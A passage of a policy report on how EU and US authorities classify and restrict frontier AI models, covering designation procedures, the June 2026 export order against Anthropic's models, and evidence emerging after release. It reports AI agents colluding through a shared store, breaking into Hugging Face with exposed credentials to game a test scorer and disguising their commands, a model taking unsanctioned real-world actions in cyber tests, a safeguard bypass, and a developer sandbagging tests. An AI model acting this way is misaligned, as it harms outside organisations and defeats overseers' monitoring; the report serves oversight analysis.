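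More detailed criteria for designation may not come soon. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document listed them among the rules the Commission had given lower priority for 2026.

The small model's provider would have duties only once the Commission informed it of the designation, whereas the company with the weak model had them from the day its model crossed the threshold. The Commission would also have to justify the designation, rather than wait for the provider to argue against it.

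### Asking for reassessment

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but no sooner than six months after the decision. The provider must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission designated the small model on January 11, 2027, the provider could ask from July 11.

The progress of other models might count as a new reason. Suppose that by July the leading models score 20 points higher than the small model on benchmarks where it used to match them. The level required for high-impact capabilities rises as the leading models improve, so the provider could argue that its model no longer meets that level. This argument would be weaker if the Commission had relied on the model's reach when designating it and the model still had 12,000 business users.

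The Commission must consider the request but doesn't have to reassess the model. If it reassesses and decides on October 1 to keep the designation, the provider can ask again from April 1, 2028.

This right covers only models that the Commission has designated on the basis of Annex XIII. The provider of a model that entered the class by passing 10^25 FLOP has no equivalent right and can send arguments only with the original notification. A model that was among the best in 2025 could therefore still be in the class in 2028, long after newer models had overtaken it. The Commission could perhaps agree to reassess it, but neither Article 52 nor the guidelines describe a procedure for this.

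### What has happened so far

The Commission has been able to accept arguments and designate models since August 2, 2025, a year before it could impose fines. It expected providers that were already training or planning systemic-risk models to notify it within two weeks of that date. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027, to comply with the Act.

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a notification, a rebuttal, a qualified alert or a designation. The Commission must publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public.

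Providers may well have notified models privately. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, and that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their heavier duties. The AI Office must therefore have had some idea of which providers these were, although it could have worked this out from public information.

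The scientific panel has existed only since June 2026, so nobody could have sent a qualified alert in the first ten months. Its early work has mostly concerned safety incidents. In October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The panel helped write questions for the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions were about models that had escaped containment and what the companies had changed as a result, and none asked whether a model belonged in the class.

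The lack of a list matters most to companies that modify other providers' models, because their duties under the one-third rule depend on the original model's class. They have to ask the original provider for the class or guess it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many other parts of the AI Act in July 2026 but apparently not this procedure. The European Commission marks the Omnibus's changes in its online text of the Act and shows none in Articles 51 and 52. According to Holistic AI, Annex XIII is also unchanged since its adoption.

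### Objections to the procedure

One objection is that a provider has to compare its model with rival models it can't inspect. The provider doesn't know their training compute or their results on private tests, and it may have only two weeks to prepare its arguments.

The definition of high-impact capabilities makes this easier, because it covers only "recorded" capabilities. The provider can use published scores, and it can often pay for access to a rival's model and run the benchmarks itself. Such testing works less well for dangerous abilities, since a rival's safeguards may block questions about hacking or biology, and it doesn't work at all for a restricted model like Mythos Preview.

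The Commission can make the comparison more easily than a provider can, because it can request information from every provider and test their models. But it has to protect each company's secrets, so it might reject a provider's arguments partly because of evidence about a rival that the provider can't see. It could reduce this problem by publishing a few reference scores that any model has to stay below to avoid designation.

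Others may object that the Commission has too much discretion. It decides which models are the most advanced, how far behind them a model must be to avoid designation, and how to weigh the criteria in Annex XIII. Defenders usually reply that a precise rule would soon be out of date, and that the Commission has to give reasons and hear the provider first. A provider can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but a case can take years, and by then the model may be obsolete.

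In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) raises nearly the opposite concern, that providers have too much influence. Lena argues that the AI Office enforces definitions it has little power over, and that even the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on the companies' own criteria. The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy that would show the choices behind a company's safety claims, such as what it counts as a conclusive test and when it stops testing.

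Her point applies to rebuttals too, because a provider chooses the benchmarks in its notice and has a reason to want low scores. The Commission can run its own tests, but not on a model the provider hasn't trained yet. When a rebuttal relies on a forecast, the Commission could ask the provider to commit in advance to particular benchmarks and methods, and then check the results when training ends.

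The number of cases may become a bigger problem than any of these. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter warned that the threshold may soon cover hundreds of models, and asked for a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 48 new models above the threshold in 2028. If providers contested the presumption for half of these models, the Commission would have to decide roughly two cases a month under a standard it had never explained in a published decision.

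## Designation by security agencies in the United States

The US government keeps its threshold for a "covered frontier model" secret, even from developers. In June 2026 it also restricted two of Anthropic's models under export law without publishing any criteria for doing so. The EU, by contrast, has published its definition of a systemic-risk model and its criteria for designating one, although the Commission has yet to publish a decision that applies them.

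### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. It covers only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model doesn't become a covered frontier model by excelling at biology or persuasion. In Section 3, as published in the Federal Register, Trump gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks.

The first was to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold for designation. The order leaves "such a determination" to the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser and the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA. This could mean that the Director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model reaches it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adopts the second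 reading.

The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer that takes part can:

1. ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
3. work with officials to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

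The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a company hands over a model on September 1, partners might get it on October 1 and everyone else on October 15. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*.

Developers have no procedure for contesting a designation. Under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. However, the order sets no penalty for developers that stay out of the framework.

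Trump also wrote that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot use Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its export powers to require a licence for two models.

### An unpublished framework

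Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order makes the benchmarking process classified but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended meetings at the White House. In Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026), they described a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. They said the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

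This description does not seem to fit the order, which calls for a threshold on cyber tests rather than a reference that changes over time. The best model at hacking in 2026 might still be above the threshold in 2028 but far behind the state of the art, and its developer would not know which standard applied.

The framework excludes open-weight models, although the 30 days before release would be more valuable for these models than for closed ones, because developers can't recall them afterward. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release. Testers therefore examine something similar to the final product, but the government learns little about the months when only the developer's staff can use the model. The America First Policy Institute is worried about that period.

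During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it.

A second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the White House did not let the participating companies scan or photograph the final document, so they have been working largely from memory. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling companies that they would know when they were making a new frontier model. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry, including smaller developers, still doesn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are.

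Little is publicly known about how officials have used the framework since. In late August, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA was taking a key role in the testing, but its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies had been sued and that the advocacy group Protect Democracy had criticized the secrecy. The government has not published a list of covered frontier models, so outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has designated any.

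### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work.

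Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement covered access to either product by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both products for everyone.

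Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown. The first lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the first power before. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. If so, the Amazon report was probably the new information between June 9 and June 12.

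Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided evidence only verbally. Anthropic's main defence was a comparison with other models. Its staff later confirmed that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

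This was a marginal-risk argument. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but the government has not published any evidence against it.

However, the comparison doesn't settle the whole question, because a complete bypass of safeguards is more dangerous in a stronger model. Someone who achieved one on Fable 5 would get the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model. An official could therefore reasonably worry about a bypass that had so far produced only minor results. Anthropic answered that this bypass was narrow, and that nobody had found a universal one that opened up a wide range of hacking abilities.

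Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked the department about this on June 18. In the letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to lift the restriction. Lutnick doesn't answer these questions in the passages of his later letters that journalists and lawyers have quoted.

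### Lifting the restrictions

On June 26, Lutnick partly reversed the order, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026).

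Lutnick wrote that the department had evaluated the risk of diversion and that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he also mentioned, without elaborating, a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He didn't explain how the concerns about the bypass had been resolved, and he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

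Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, therefore became available again first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. This order makes sense if the department was mainly worried about who could use the model. It knew which organisations would get Mythos 5, but anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On June 30 the department withdrew the controls on both products. Lutnick attributed the decision to an evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His letter listed three commitments by Anthropic:

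- to look for security risks and address them
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique from the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

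It isn't clear which of these changes persuaded the department. According to Anthropic, government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier may have mattered less than the commitments.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the June 12 letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said it followed an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was CAISI's function. He didn't say what CAISI had tested before June 12, or what result would have prevented the letter.

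### Model, product or developer

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, so the department could have been classifying that model, the two products built on it, or the company that made them. None of these interpretations is consistent with all of the department's actions.

If the department was classifying the model, that would explain why the first letter covered both products. But then it should have treated them alike on June 26, and a new classifier around the model should have made little difference on June 30.

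A classification of the products explains those later decisions better, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had different safeguards and different users. But it doesn't explain why the bypass of Fable 5 led the department to also restrict Mythos 5. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass, and Anthropic was already choosing who could use it.

Some of the facts suggest that the department was classifying the developer rather than the model. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could apparently do what the Amazon researchers had made Fable 5 do, and the commitments of June 30 also cover Anthropic's future models. Lutnick also reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments, a condition that depends on the company's conduct and not on any property of a model. But the department did not restrict Claude Opus 4.8 and the company's other models, as it presumably would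 have if it had been classifying Anthropic as a whole.

The best description is probably that the department restricted access to two named products, then made continued access depend partly on the developer's behaviour. If the restriction had applied only to the models, a successor equally good at hacking would start without one. Under the June 30 commitments, however, Anthropic has to work with the government on the successor's release from the beginning.

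Lawyers are also unsure what the controlled item was. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered model weights, but foreign customers could use Fable 5 without the weights leaving Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that the department treated remote access as an export, although the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. On a narrower reading, the department was trying to control the model's dangerous outputs. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a wider shift from controlling items such as weights and code to controlling who may use a capability and for what purpose.

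Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the letter in court, arguing that the department had exceeded its legal authority.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On June 26, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced three models in its GPT-5.6 series. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it gave the models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it accepted this as a short-term step and didn't want it to become the long-term default. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

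| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form of the restriction | A licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | A request |
| Public reason | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | No specific finding |
| First users during the restriction | More than 100 US organisations, for Mythos 5 only | A small group of partners |
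| Commitments | Three, which also cover future models | No formal list made public |
| Wait for general users | 19 days without Fable 5 | About two weeks |

OpenAI published some comparisons that a regulator could have used. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, the strongest of the three models, Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But Sol did not reach the "critical" cyber threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself.

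A comparison with existing models would give a stronger reason to restrict Sol than Terra, because OpenAI described Terra's performance as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already on the market. Yet OpenAI held back all three models. Officials may have asked it to, or it may have found a single launch simpler. Neither has explained the decision, so the case doesn't show whether officials were comparing capabilities.

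OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request. But it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress argues that the export order was an implicit threat to every other developer. Kessler's testimony supports this view. When a congressman asked him how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the route in the executive order.

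### The dispute over secret criteria

Many of the critics accept that the government should review powerful models before release. Anthropic says officials should be able to block unsafe ones through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is mostly about how much of that process the public and the companies under review should be able to see.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes the most detailed proposal. Officials would publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation and the standard of evidence required. De Mooy says a developer should be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. The review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. The developer would get a written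 explanation, with secret details removed, and could appeal to a different authority.

De Mooy takes her precedent from export control. For decades, US export rules have set public thresholds, such as for the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. An exporter could check its product against a threshold without knowing how officials had chosen the threshold. For AI, she suggests a public screen based on computing or capability, followed by classified tests.

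The Commerce Department could have tried something similar in June. Mayer Brown raised the possibility of a published control, which could go into 0Y521, a temporary category in the export rules.

The White House has said little in public to defend the secrecy, but there are two serious arguments for it. One is that detailed criteria could reveal national security information. A foreign government that saw a list of the hacking abilities that most worry the NSA might learn which American systems are weak, or what the NSA's own hackers can do. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should remain classified.

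The other argument is that a developer that knows the threshold can stay just below it. De Mooy concedes this for training compute, which a company can plan to keep under a published limit. For a test of hacking ability, the harm depends on how the company lowers the score. If the public threshold is 50% and a new model scores 52%, the company could avoid review by making the model slightly worse at hacking so that it scores 49%, but the model would also be slightly less dangerous. It would be much worse if the company trained the model to fail the test questions while keeping its real ability. That is harder to do if the questions are secret, and officials can keep them secret even if they publish the threshold.

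The largest developers may be able to work out a secret threshold, because they can ask officials whether a model under development meets the designation. If a company asked about three versions and the government designated only the strongest, the company would know roughly where the threshold was. A small developer without that access would not, so secrecy gives a further advantage to the companies that already have the closest contact with officials.

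Even if the criteria were published, the same official may both set the standard and apply it. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, while government agencies still make the final decision. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, though adding them would take time and resources. The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners. Without such criteria, a hospital or bank that doesn't get early access can't tell what it would have to change.

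The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* takes a more favourable view of the order, arguing that a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities is a firmer basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order. This is a fair point about the measure, since a direct test of hacking should identify dangerous models better than a count of operations. But if only the government can see the benchmark, no one else can check whether it works.

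### Questions for Congress

The Congressional Research Service raised further problems in its July review of the order. The voluntary framework may miss dangerous models if a major developer declines to take part, if officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. Federal systems would also hold sensitive details about the strongest models in one place, which could attract attackers. The order relies on existing budgets and does not make clear who will pay for the new work or which organisations should do the technical parts.

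The service asked Congress to consider whether to keep the voluntary approach or require tests of certain models before release. The FRONTIER Act is one of the bills that would put rules for frontier models into law. A law could also provide safeguards such as notice, deadlines and a right of appeal, which neither the order nor the export letters provide. The Center for American Progress wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and subject to court review.

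The service says Congress might also consider how the suspension of Anthropic's models affects companies' willingness to comply. OpenAI agreed to a request two weeks after the suspension, which suggests that the threat of suspension works on a company with a closed model and a large American business. It may work less well on others. A developer could avoid both the review and the risk of a sudden licence requirement by publishing its weights, since the framework excludes open-weight models and no later order can recall the copies.

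## Reopening the classification of a released model

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, apparently because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. The model hadn't changed. Evidence that a model is in the wrong class often appears after release, when outsiders can test the model with better methods and people use it in ways its developer never tried.

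The effect of a new finding depends on what determines a model's class. In California only training compute counts, so no test result or incident can change a model's class. In the EU, the Commission ignores safeguards when it classifies a model, so proof that a model's filters are weak mostly affects what its provider has to do next. The class itself may be affected by proof that the model can break into a company's network.

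### Higher scores from an unchanged model

A high score is strong evidence of a model's ability if testers have ruled out cheating, because a model rarely completes a long and difficult task by luck. A low score is much weaker evidence of inability, because later testers may raise it with better prompts, more time for each answer or new tools.

Tests before release therefore tend to give a lower bound on a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. Mythos 5 completed some that no public model had completed in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities without writing harder tasks.

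A regulator that retests a released model and gets a higher score should also retest the reference model. Suppose a model scores 60% on a hacking test in January, and the leading model scores 75%. In August, testers give both models a better program for running commands, and the scores rise to 72% and 88%. If the upper class includes every model that scores at least 70%, the first model now belongs in it. If the class includes only models within five points of the leader, the first model is still outside, because it is 16 points behind. A regulator that compared the new 72% with the old 75% would see a gap of only three points and wrongly move the model into the upper class.

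### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

New benchmarks can also change a comparison. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined the public evidence. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a hacking version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

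Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, the process of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval, 1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain.

Epoch AI found two reasons why the models had looked equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners got a much stronger version in April. Many of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, and the gap became clear only on newer ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A regulator that had relied on the early results would have had a good reason to review its classification.

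The researchers also had to correct some scores. ExploitGym contains 898 software flaws, but its makers estimated that only 60 to 70% of them allow the kind of attack the test requires. Epoch AI therefore treated 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the maximum. A model that exploits 292 flaws scores 33% before this correction and 50% after it, so the correction would move it from below a 40% cut-off to above it.

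The evidence on finding flaws was weaker, because no unsaturated benchmark measured how well models find them in source code. Epoch AI looked at the flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found that the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so people may have found more flaws simply because they searched more. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

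Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Counts of flaws found in real use show what happens outside a test, but they depend on the money and effort people put in as well as on the model's ability. A fairer test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and code.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

Outside reviewers can also check a developer's reasoning without testing the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered its models up to July 15. In it, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developer's intentions) from very low to low.

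In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of this rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

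This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

If a model is safe mainly because it isn't very capable, better tools or further training could make its low rating out of date within months. A regulator that accepted METR's conclusion should therefore plan to reassess the model soon.

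In November, METR published a second review, with much more access than it had for the first, of the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic therefore disagreed about how to classify the models, although the classification was Anthropic's own and not a regulator's.

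Outsiders can't fully check METR's view. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

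Independent testers may also investigate a different question from the regulator's. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days for signs that AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research, and didn't try to verify compliance with any company threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature for some risks because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

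### When a provider must update its report

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to give the AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, including the reasons why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code gives these examples:

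- A condition comes true that the company had listed in advance as one that would undo its reasoning.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access to tools change materially, for instance through further training or more computing for each answer.
- People use the model, or build it into products, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or near miss involves the model or a similar one.
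- New research shows that the earlier tests were misleading, or produces much better ones.

The company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. If it is changing the model itself, it must complete the new assessment before it releases the change. It should then send the AI Office the updated report within five business days, although a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and take up to 15 business days longer to send the full one.

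A company must also update the report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. It can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk.

The schedule has some gaps. If a company released a model on March 1, it would owe an update by September 1, but a stronger model planned for September 20 would remove that duty. The older model would then probably no longer be among the company's most capable, so the schedule might never apply to it again, even if millions of people still used it. The exception for unchanged models is also risky, because testers may have learned how to get much better performance from the same model. In both cases the company would still have to respond to the listed events, but it could do so only if it noticed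 them.

An updated report can lead a company to add safeguards or withdraw a model, but it doesn't change the model's EU class. These reports cover only models that are already in the upper class. The provider of a strong model below the compute threshold may have no report to update, so the Commission has to learn about the model in another way, such as through an alert from the scientific panel.

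### Incident reports

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the Code. For companies that have signed, the Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What the model helped to cause | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
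| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model helped to cause the harm. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. These details are the most useful for classification because they can show whether the harm came from something new the model did or mostly from a person's actions.

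California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. The definition is narrower than the EU's. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in tests designed to provoke it doesn't count.

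All these deadlines start only when somebody notices the incident, which can take a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' cyber tests and disclosed three cases in which a model had got into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth case among them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which a first check flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other cases as serious.

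An incident may also reveal more about a model's tendencies than about its abilities. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran Mythos 5 on a hacking challenge 43 times, and that in nine runs (21%) the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 35%. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses on general-release models such as Fable 5, so the result is good evidence about the underlying model but weak evidence about the risk from Fable 5 as customers use it.

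### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and mostly studied the period from July 7 to 13. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

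OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software store. They looked for a general way to fool the program that scored the test. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

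Developers' tests usually measure what one agent can do, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents in this incident together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A score for one agent may therefore understate what an attacker could do with hundreds of copies.

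Test records were also less reliable than they had seemed. In about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands as different ones. All the cases the investigators saw were small in scale. But testers use such records to find and discard runs in which a model cheated, so even occasional false entries could leave scores too high.

The break-in doesn't show that OpenAI put a released model in the wrong class. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, and OpenAI had said in June that Sol didn't reach the company's "critical" cyber threshold. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release. Nobody has published an estimate of what Sol would have done without the prototype.

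The attack surprised even well-informed people. In February and March, METR had assessed the risks from agents inside four large developers, with the companies' cooperation (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026). One of the investigators called the break-in "a major warning shot" in the Planned Obsolescence essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

No regulator is publicly known to have changed a model's class because of it. In the EU there may have been little to change. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so the prototype may never have had a class, and Sol was presumably in the Act's highest class already. The Commission's investigation in October concerned how models had escaped containment. California sued OpenAI in November over its safeguards, the Los Angeles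 Times reported, but the state's frontier class depends only on compute.

OpenAI itself made the public changes. It paused parts of the development of its next model, Astra, on August 7 after internal tests put the model above the "critical" threshold, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). On August 18 the company said it would slow development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily reported on August 21. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outsiders investigate the causes of the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would give regulators evidence from near misses as well as disasters.

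### Moving a model down

A regulator could reasonably move a model to a lower class if its original score was wrong, if newer models have overtaken it under a relative standard, or if better defences have made its abilities less dangerous. Regulators rarely do this, partly because it is much harder to prove that a model can't do something than to prove that it can.

Suppose a model fails a hacking task in 100 out of 100 independent attempts. The testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But at a rate near 3%, an attacker who runs it 1,000 times might still succeed about 30 times. The estimate also applies only to the prompts and tools that the testers used. A single verified success, by contrast, shows that the model can do the task.

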